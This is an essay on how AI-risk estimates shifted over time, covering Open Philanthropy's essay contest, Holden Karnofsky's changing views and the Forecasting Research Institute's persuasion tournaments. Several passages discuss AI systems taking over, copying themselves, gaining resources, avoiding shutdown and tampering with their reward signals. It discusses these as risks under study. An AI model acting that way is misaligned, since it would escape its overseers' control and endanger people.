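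Different ways of combining the comparisons put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's current resources that AI would end up controlling averaged about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control, to fall between these two sets of averages. Beckstead's 15% does too, so a judge could admire this essay and accept its conclusions without lowering their estimate. After the exercise, Freitas-Groff thought extinction was less likely than before and AI was more important.

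*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is an updated version of an essay that won Michael Cohen a third prize. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not wipe them out, because no human has ever killed everyone and an AI that did would be a very bad imitation. Most of the opposing arguments depend on some part of the imitator starting to pursue plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator may need to work out a plan to predict what a person would do, but that it can do this without carrying out the plan.

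This argument is persuasive for pure imitators, but companies also train their language models by rewarding them for good results. They usually try to keep the rewarded model from straying too far from the imitator it started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard is not reliable. Cohen's later work therefore limits how much his prize essay can reassure us about the systems people build.

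**Uncertainty.** Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* won the other third prize and gave the most direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 1.6%. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a series of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. When asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, respondents gave an average answer of 23%.

Bates got from 23% to 1.6% by using a method that Toby Ord had helped develop for another problem. It combines people's answers about the separate steps into many possible worlds, each with its own level of risk. Catastrophe requires every step to happen, so a single very low probability is enough to make a world's risk low, and low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the worlds.

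In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an FTX Foundation employee who had no part in the judging objected to how Bates averaged the risk across these worlds. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. The ordinary average is 9.65%.

Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and the two are equally likely. Your overall chance of winning is the ordinary average, 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth taking because you gain $5 on average, but anyone who used the 9% would turn it down. Beckstead had asked for fair betting odds, so he needed the ordinary average.

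The choice of average could have been worth $1.5 million in prize money, because 1.6% is well below the Future Fund's 3% threshold, while 9.65% is above even its 7% threshold. Bates replied that the spread of possible worlds mattered more than any average, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a dangerous one. That is good advice about research, but it gives a funder no reason to lower its overall estimate. Another reader thought the approach was biased toward low answers because it assumed that disaster requires every step to happen. Nate Soares had made a similar objection to Carlsmith's premises.

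### What the judges said about their own views

Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning essays. They found some arguments much more compelling than others, and sometimes liked an essay for clearly defending a conclusion they rejected. He could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners.

The next day, Chris Leong asked in the discussion of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Leong thought the list of winners suggested that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI. Schukraft answered that its staff held varied opinions, and that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton," even for the judges. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, because Open Philanthropy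 had been looking for the best challenges to its views.

A judge whose estimate fell slightly, say from 15% to 12%, could honestly have given this answer, and so could a judge who stayed at 15%. The scoring is weak evidence that some views did move, since most of the marks were for changing the judges' beliefs and none of the six essays mainly argued for more worry. But the judges had to rank the essays even if none had changed their views much, and they may have ranked a sceptical essay highly because its arguments were new to them, whereas they already knew the case for worrying.

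Other commenters wanted more detail. One listed the ways the rules said an essay could inform a judge and asked whether any essay had done so. Another was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be losing interest in the danger just as it became urgent, and asked it to state its current views at the top of the announcement. A third thought most of the effort would be wasted because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

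Open Philanthropy does not appear to have later published which essays changed which judges' minds, or by how much. It had collected the judges' estimates before the contest, so it could have collected them again afterwards and published the new range without naming the judges. This would have taken little work and answered most of Leong's question.

### A panel of like-minded judges

When Schukraft announced the contest, one commenter feared that effective altruism was becoming an echo chamber and hoped for independent judges. Thorstad raised the issue of the judges' independence again after the rules were published. He said a foundation would normally put at most one or two of its own people on a judging panel and fill the rest with experts from the field. He warned that social scientists would expect a contest like this one to reinforce the group's views.

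Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink and admitted that the staff might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. They had considered adding outsiders but decided against it, because the purpose was to inform Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which an outsider could not easily represent. Several commenters agreed with him.

Thorstad and Schukraft had different worries. Only Open Philanthropy's staff could report whether an essay had changed their minds, but they were badly placed to judge whether it should have. The Future Fund had planned to give these two tasks to separate panels. If its superforecasters had recommended a large prize for an essay that didn't change Beckstead's mind, outsiders would have had some evidence that he was being stubborn. Open Philanthropy's contest could not produce such evidence.

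### Paying for an argument without accepting it

Besides the Future Fund's prizes for changing its estimates, Beckstead offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard critique of one of his positions, even if it did not move him as far as the other prizes required. Such an essay could win while his estimate stayed at 15%. His examples of earlier work that might have qualified included a piece by Garfinkel.

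Funders have good reasons to pay for arguments they reject. A clear opposing case gives other people something definite to test and may reveal which question would settle the matter. Even the best of 135 essays can be unconvincing, or make a point the judge has already allowed for.

A disappointing set of sceptical essays could raise a judge's estimate. Suppose a judge starts with an estimate of 15% and thinks the contest has a 50% chance of producing a decisive objection if the risk is low, but only a 20% chance if the risk is high. The chance of seeing no decisive objection is then 50% if the risk is low and 80% if it is high. If none appears, the judge's odds should rise by a factor of 1.6, taking the estimate from 15% to 22%. The judge would still have to pick six winners, all of which might be sceptical essays.

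## What Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and William MacAskill said over time

Ten years before these contests, Holden Karnofsky told the people most worried about AI what might change his mind, and by 2016 he had changed it. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar, and then Open Philanthropy, which he left in April 2024. He went from criticising the leading AI safety organisation to making AI one of Open Philanthropy's priorities. It is hard to tell how much more worried he became, because he rarely said how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and part of what changed was his view of whether anyone could usefully work on the problem.

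### The critic of 2012

Karnofsky wrote in a post for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a good place to send money. The Institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that would stay safe even if it became vastly more powerful than people.

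In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that a supposedly Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute built one and switched it on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked a formal argument for its safety. His reasons were that nobody would have tested the theory first and that, by the Institute's own reasoning, a small mistake could be fatal.

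Karnofsky thought building tools was safer than building agents. Google Maps works out which route scores best and shows it to you, and you decide whether to drive it. An agent would work out the best route and then take it. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop after working out the best option, as nearly all existing software did, and he complained that the Institute assumed AGI would be an agent.

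He also thought the Institute's picture of the future was too specific. Specialised AI tools might transform the world before AGI arrived and make any theory developed before then useless. Or usefulness and good behaviour might be hard to separate, since programmers often judge a system's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or unimportant.

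The first figure assumes that somebody switches on one particular kind of machine, and the second is about whether one theory would matter, so neither is an estimate of the risk from AI. Quoted alone, they could make Karnofsky sound either convinced of catastrophe or dismissive of it. In the same post he called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other organisations.

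Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that calling a program a tool does not make it much easier to get the underlying mathematics right. A systems administrator raised a more practical objection: when one of their programs reliably gave good answers, they let it act on those answers so they wouldn't have to keep responding to it. Customers now buy AI agents for much the same reason.

Karnofsky said his views were very open to revision. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the Institute, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also move him. (He thanked Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund's prizes, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for comments on a draft.)

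### Why he changed his mind

By September 2016, Karnofsky had become an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He described the change that month in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). He published a much fuller account alongside it, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The table sorts the reasons he gave in the fuller account.

| Kind of reason | What happened | What it changed |
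|---|---|---|
| Conversations with researchers | After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, without having concrete reasons to dismiss them | He had assumed that experts knew of a strong objection |
| The reception of an argument | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attracted praise in 2014, and the criticisms he saw did not convince him | He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it |
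| Progress in AI | Deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, became much more prominent | Agents now looked easier to build than tools, and their reasoning harder to inspect |
| Trust | MIRI became better run, and he grew more positive about effective altruists and about speculative projects | He gave their arguments more credit |

Karnofsky said the most important change was in how he explained experts' silence. In 2012 he had reasoned that people with relevant expertise would speak up if the danger were real, and that since they hadn't, they probably had a good counterargument they weren't bothering to share.

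This was a reasonable inference, but its strength depends on how often experts stay silent for other reasons. If they would ignore the subject 90% of the time when they had a strong counterargument and 30% of the time when they did not, their silence triples the odds that one exists. If they would ignore it 90% of the time either way, because it has nothing to do with their jobs, their silence is not evidence either way. Karnofsky came to believe something close to the second case. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

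The arguments themselves seem to have influenced Karnofsky less. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He was surprised that AI researchers did not criticize it harshly, and that none of them used his own distinction between tools and agents against it. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 confirmed his impression that no strong hidden objection existed.

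Karnofsky is a fairly clear example of someone who became more concerned about AI risk because the criticism was weak. But the critics who disappointed him included AI researchers outside effective altruism, and he had changed his mind before Ben Garfinkel, Katja Grace and the other main internal critics published their objections, so his change of mind is not evidence of how he responded to them.

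If Nuño Sempere is right about selection, the lack of good refutations is weak evidence that none are possible. Karnofsky partly avoided this problem by talking to researchers instead of waiting for them to publish. But the three technical advisers he especially relied on, including Amodei, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He admitted that they were not a representative sample.

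Karnofsky also saw progress in reinforcement learning as a sign that future AI systems would be agents whose reasoning people could not easily follow, which is a reason to expect more danger whenever they arrive. He wrote that during 2015 he had significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come.

### A priority without a high probability

Open Philanthropy had decided to make AI a major priority several months before Karnofsky explained his change of mind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, May 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at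 least 1%.

This was an estimate of timelines, and only a lower bound. Someone who believed the chance was 50% could honestly have written "at least 10%". That lower bound is enough to justify a grant that would be worthwhile at 10%, but readers can't tell from it what the funder's actual estimate is, and they will tend to remember the only number they saw.

Karnofsky gave no number for the danger itself. In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he expected progress in AI to be mostly good for the world. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", allowing for the precautions he expected people to take. He treated deliberate misuse as a separate risk. He had seen very large differences of opinion on accidents and said he could imagine changing his mind significantly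 within a year or so.

Karnofsky therefore thought that the most discussed kind of catastrophe was fairly unlikely, even though he had just committed a major funder to AI risk. This makes his change of mind less dramatic than it first appears. He could, for example, have thought an accident had a 2% chance, called that unlikely, and still considered it one of the most important problems in the world. His 2012 post doesn't contain an estimate for comparison, so we can't say how far his probability rose, or whether it rose at all.

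### His statements in 2023 and 2025

By July 2023 Karnofsky was spending all his time on AI. In an interview that month, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that simply training AI systems to do what looks nice to us "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously." He was surprised that so few people believed both. He thought some researchers were too confident that the problem was easy and others too confident that it was hopeless.

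Karnofsky did not think a takeover would necessarily kill everyone, because the AI systems might give up very little by leaving people alone on one planet. He disagreed more strongly with the idea that everything would be fine if AI systems did what their owners wanted, since a terrible person might own them. He considered loss of control the biggest single issue, but said he would still work on AI full time if he knew it would never happen. By then his concerns covered much more than the accident scenario he had once disputed with MIRI.

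In an essay he discussed in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky had responded to people who think disaster is nearly certain unless humanity does many difficult things right. He argued that humanity could handle AI badly and still avoid disaster by luck. The first systems with roughly human abilities might cooperate because they were too weak to take over, and people could then put huge numbers of them to work on safety. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10%, even if the effort to prevent one barely grew and produced no surprising breakthroughs.

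This is another lower bound, this time on safety. It implies that the risk in this careless world is below 90%, which leaves a wide range. He also said that each of the main arguments for near-certain doom seemed less than 50% likely to be right. He could still have put doom above 50%. If three independent arguments each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them was enough for disaster, the chance of disaster would be about 78%.

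The closest thing to an overall estimate from Karnofsky dates from July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. The interviewers' summary of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* attributes to him "roughly 50/50 odds on things going well even if we remain reckless". That estimate has no deadline and assumes that society goes on being reckless, and a future that doesn't go well need not be an existential catastrophe. In the interview itself, he said that the risk of some person using AI to take over the world forever was serious but below 50%.

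The earlier 10% was a minimum and concerned only takeover, so he could have believed 50% all along. The two figures therefore don't show that he had become much more optimistic, although an actual rise from 10% to 50% would multiply the odds of a good outcome by nine.

His account of how his views had changed is more useful than the figures. Around the start of 2025 he had shared a private document called "Less Dignity, More Hope". "Less dignity" referred to the political response to AI. In 2023 governments and well-known scientists had seemed ready to take extreme risks seriously, but since then even moderate attempts at regulation had met great hostility. He rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10.

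The hope came mainly from the pace of progress. Older writing about superintelligence often included a chart on which AI rises slowly past a bird and a chimpanzee, then shoots past the least intelligent human and Einstein almost at once. Karnofsky thinks events have disproved that chart. He estimates that AI reached the level of a bird no earlier than about 2019 and had passed the bottom of the human range by 2023. Researchers had since had two and a half years to study systems clever enough to be informative but not clever enough to take over.

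In 2012 Karnofsky complained that MIRI proposed to bet the world on a theory that nobody could test and that relied on a sudden jump to AGI. Garfinkel also doubted the jump in 2018. By 2025 AI seemed to be advancing without it, and people could test safety ideas on real systems. Karnofsky credits the evidence rather than any critic, much as Toby Ord did when language models changed his view of the accident story.

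How reassuring this is depends on how long this period lasts, and Karnofsky said it might last only a little longer. He said researchers had not found AI systems trying to get money for themselves or set up copies that nobody could shut down. But he added that companies would probably start training systems in ways more likely to produce such behaviour. His optimism therefore reflects the evidence available in mid-2025. He does not appear to have given a more recent estimate.

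Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, who co-founded the company and is its president. This conflict of interest might tempt him to understate the danger, but it would not easily explain why he says the world is handling AI about as badly as it can, or why he would prefer everyone to go more slowly.

### An institution without a single number

Open Philanthropy appears never to have adopted a single official probability of AI catastrophe. Its first brief study of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it "plausible" that machines would perform many or even all human cognitive tasks this century. Coefficient Giving has kept the study online with a note that its thinking has since changed. The change may be large, but "plausible" is too vague to measure it against.

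Open Philanthropy has a good reason not to give one number. Karnofsky said in 2016 that it deliberately gives a lot of weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers, and these people disagree. Among the judges of its essay contest, the highest odds of catastrophe were about 19 times the lowest, so an average might not match any judge's view.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell when Open Philanthropy's views have changed, or how much the departures of Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith shifted the balance of opinion among its staff.

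Schukraft reported that in December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, 28 times the prize money it awarded to the six winning essays. It was willing to pay for evidence that might show it was wrong. But a funder might pay for that research because it is worried about AI, because it is unsure, or because it wants better forecasts on many subjects.

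### Why spending says little about probability

Open Philanthropy's budget can't substitute for the estimate it won't publish, because spending more on AI would not necessarily mean it thinks the danger has grown. When Karnofsky argued for making AI a priority, he judged causes by their importance, by how much other people neglected them, and by whether money could achieve anything. The probability of catastrophe affects only the first of these.

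Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest doubt had been whether anyone could make progress on it. He used to think early work would be useless because AI would look completely different by the time it became dangerous. He changed his mind after learning about technical problems researchers could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal. A change of mind like this can lead someone to spend much more on AI risk without becoming more worried about it.

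A funder's spending also depends on what other donors do. Karnofsky recalled that in 2015, just as he became convinced the risk was real, he wondered whether the cause still needed him. *Superintelligence* had attracted a lot of attention, and Elon Musk had given money for AI safety research. If those developments had persuaded enough other funders, Karnofsky might have raised his estimate of the danger while deciding to spend less on it.

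A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and an extra million dollars would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Some years later, the funder thinks the risk is 20%, but other donors have paid for the best projects, and a million dollars now removes only one forty-thousandth of the risk. The same money then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000, so the case for another grant is half as strong even though the estimated risk has doubled.

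Funders also have to decide when to spend. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) asks how good a grant must be before Open Philanthropy recommends it. If a funder lowers that standard, its AI spending can rise along with its spending on everything else. Open Philanthropy's larger commitment to AI in 2016 was mainly of senior staff time, because it was not sure it would find very large grants to make that year.

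Even when spending follows from someone's beliefs about the risk, it may not be independent evidence. Karnofsky wrote that his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. Treating his change of mind and the grants that followed as separate signs that those worried about AI were winning the argument would count much of the same judgement twice.

### MacAskill and the value of the future

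How much a funder cares about future generations can also matter more than how likely it thinks catastrophe is. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, brought this issue to a wide audience in 2022 with *What We Owe the Future*. The book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If the future could contain enormous numbers of people, even a small reduction in the risk of losing it might be worth a great deal. A longtermist can therefore rank AI among their top priorities whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 20%.

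Karnofsky gave AI a similar priority for a different reason. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said he gave only a minority of his moral weight to the argument from vast future populations. He worked on AI because he thought the danger was close and serious enough to compete with other causes even if the future counted for much less. Someone who finds longtermism unconvincing has to believe that catastrophe is more likely, or will come sooner, to justify the same grant.

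MacAskill's support for longtermism therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or whether the critics changed his mind. Karnofsky gave reasons, with dates, for changing his mind but few usable numbers, and Open Philanthropy's numbers all date from a single point in time.

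## Experiments in which sceptics and worriers tried to persuade each other

Holden Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith and the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest came across sceptical arguments over months or years, while much else was happening. An experiment can better isolate the effect of argument. The organisers ask people for a probability, have them debate opponents for weeks, then ask again and collect their reasons for any change. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has done this twice with AI risk. Both times, participants mostly kept their original views.

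### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, in four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, and later superforecasters and experts worked together. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

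*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tournament's median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

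According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction this century. Their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to a little over 1.5%, on the assumption that AGI or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070. That is still well below the 5% or so that the least worried of Open Philanthropy's contest judges gave for existential catastrophe. A conditional estimate can be four times the unconditional one only if the condition has at most a one-in-four chance of coming true, so a single person with these numbers would have to think AGI by 2070 fairly unlikely.

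About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament was to some extent a debate between effective altruists and outsiders with good forecasting records, although attending a meetup doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and the 42% covers experts on every risk, not only AI. The tournament may also have made AI experts look more worried than they are, since people who already fear extinction are probably more willing to spend four months discussing it.

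Open Philanthropy rewarded this tournament's results as the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Schukraft noted that Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but he did not say whether the results had changed those views.

### A longer argument between fewer people

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because the participants never really engaged with one another. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely met the case for AI extinction before, and had too many other questions to answer to absorb it in a couple of months. By contrast, Peter McCluskey, who took part, had been exposed for so long to LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people considered recent progress hype, and he had no answer ready for them.

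Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation with a smaller study in April and May 2023, which Open Philanthropy funded. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended several of them, so this group was close to the people whose estimates matter most for funding.

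For eight weeks the camps debated on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view and then help look for evidence that might change it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

The sceptics also had more to study. The organisers asked them to read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching list of sceptical essays for the worried camp, who heard the opposing case mainly from superforecasters rather than from critiques by Ben Garfinkel or Katja Grace. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for worry persuades sceptics than of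 whether the critiques persuade worried people.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive under permanent AI rule would not count, although Toby Ord would probably call it an existential catastrophe.

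| Camp | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Each camp's median estimate moved toward the other's. The worried camp's median odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so neither camp was clearly more stubborn. The worried camp's median odds were still about 210 times the sceptics', down from about 330 times.

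### Why participants changed their numbers

None of the worried participants raised their estimate, and five left it alone. The other six lowered theirs by 55 percentage points between them.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on takeovers that leave people alive |
| 60% | 30% | Public concern had made a coordinated slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Other people had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
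| 22.9% | 17.5% | Our species' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than it had seemed |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation now looked likely to reduce the risk |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six cited the response from governments and the public, and they account for 38 of the 55 points. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and by the end of May many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. The fall in the worried camp's median, the institute's headline figure for that camp, reflects one person's change of estimate. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and the same person ranked sixth before and after. That person went from 25% to 20% because of how other people had reacted in the previous couple of months.

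The participant whose estimate fell from 65% to 55% gave some credit to the discussions, but now put about 10% on an AI takeover that did not kill everyone. The two figures still add up to 65%, so on a definition like Ord's, this person was probably as worried as before.

The participant who revised a historical comparison is therefore the clearest case of someone lowering their estimate because of evidence about the argument itself. The one who went from 21% to 18% may be another, since they had left regulation out of their original model and the sceptics had insisted throughout that society would react to the danger. News that seems to support an opponent's argument may persuade people more than the argument would alone. The study can't separate the effects of the news and the argument because it had no comparison group of worried people who lived through the same two months without debating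 anyone.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one left theirs unchanged. The eleventh had mistyped their original forecast. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about the period when AI is gaining on humans but has not clearly overtaken them, which might resemble the tension between a rising power and an established one. Another became more worried that AI systems would try to gain power whatever their goals, but lowered their overall estimate to 2% because new regulation seemed likely to make the technology stagnate. The same political response could therefore lower estimates in both camps.

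One sceptic, who started at one in 100 million, raised the forecast tenfold without being won over by an argument about AI. This person guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and realised that any change would almost certainly be upward. People who can see that their estimate will rise on average should raise it now.

### Questions that might have settled it

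The organisers also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 quick forecasts and four longer ones. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk if it was. Those two numbers and their overall estimate imply their estimate of the risk if the answer was no.

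The table gives median answers to some of the most revealing questions. All of them concern events by 2030, except the one about economic growth. The last two columns show the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer turns out to be yes and if it turns out to be no.

| Question | Chance of yes: sceptics | Chance of yes: worried | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Worried camp's risk if yes / no |
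|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the US government require testing of AI before release? | 10% | 80% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| Do evaluators find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Does the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Do at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates? | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
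| Does AI solve novel mathematical problems? | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| Does the world economy grow over 15% in a year by 2070? | 2% | 43% | 0.5% / 0.10% | 26% / 20% |

The camps disagreed most about government testing, with medians 70 percentage points apart, yet the answer would not change the median estimate in either camp. They were also far apart on explosive economic growth, but across both camps, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought less likely. One of the worried participants saw it as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Another argued that people could enjoy such growth only if they had learned to control AI.

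The question that did most to bring the camps together was about AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would have to find all three by the end of 2030. The institute shows how much this would help with a typical pair from opposite camps, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake's estimate of the risk was 0.2% and Yael's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. After a yes they would be about 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. After a no they would be about 19.2 points apart. The expected gap weights these by the chance of each answer:

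**expected gap = P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no**

The pair's combined chance of a yes was about 22%, so the expected gap is 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Learning the answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point, or roughly 5%. The institute's official measure uses a logarithmic scale and gives a similar result. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the case where the answer is no and Yael becomes less worried.

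The 5% figure is less feeble than it sounds, because no single question could have had much effect. Under the rule Carlsmith applies to small probabilities, sceptics who started at 0.1% had to predict small changes on average. Several surprising answers together might also move people much further, but the organisers did not ask about combinations.

A better reason to distrust the cruxes is that people seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds. The worried participants mostly said that new policies would make little difference to their estimates, but policy news was later the most common reason they gave for lowering them. They also estimated twice what the risk would be if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their starting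 estimate.

### Why the gap survived

Misunderstanding now looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the arguments they gave for their opponents' side closely matched those their opponents gave. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that someone can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength, but 80 hours should give a careful person a fair chance of appreciating it.

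The weakness of the sceptics' arguments explains more of why the worriers were not persuaded. The sceptics mainly argued that too many things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing every human is very hard, and that theories about AI deserve little weight without real examples. People who work on AI safety have already heard these arguments, and many of them reply, as Nate Soares did to Carlsmith, that survival also needs many things to go right. The participants' exchanges contain few detailed refutations of particular arguments for worry. If the worried camp had already allowed for the sceptics' points, they were right not to change their estimates.

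But this can't be the full explanation, because more of the material was new to the sceptics, and they barely changed their forecasts either. Even without a new argument, two people who trust each other's judgement should be troubled to find their odds 200 times apart. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most of the other forecasts were higher, but few people gave a reason like that.

The answers about what would change participants' minds suggest why. The near-term question that mattered most to the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried camp, it was whether AI safety researchers would become less worried. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not move at all. Both camps were looking for a change of mind among people like themselves.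 They may have meant only that such people would change their minds for good reasons, which is sensible. Even so, a critic's argument has little chance of persuading the other camp until someone that camp already trusts accepts it.

The distrust seems to come from disagreement about which claim needs proving. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid extinction was the extraordinary claim. The worried participants reasoned that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, so they thought the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside far cleverer machines. Both starting points are defensible, and eight weeks of discussion produced very little evidence about which one fits AI.

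Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement in the earlier tournament. They think it would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong or rewarded for being right, as with forecasts of extinction by 2100. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

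The overestimate suggests that these participants had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be harmless for years and then lethal would make them too. The incentive problem applies to both sides, since a sceptic who says 0.1% is no more likely to be embarrassed by 2030 than a worrier who says 25%. In the 2023 study, the institute paid people by the hour, so they had even less money at stake in being right.

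The explanation I find most convincing is that the camps disagree about the long run. (The table uses the final medians for existential catastrophe. "Severe harm" means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, with AI as the cause.)

| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried participants | Worried odds ÷ sceptical odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 210 |
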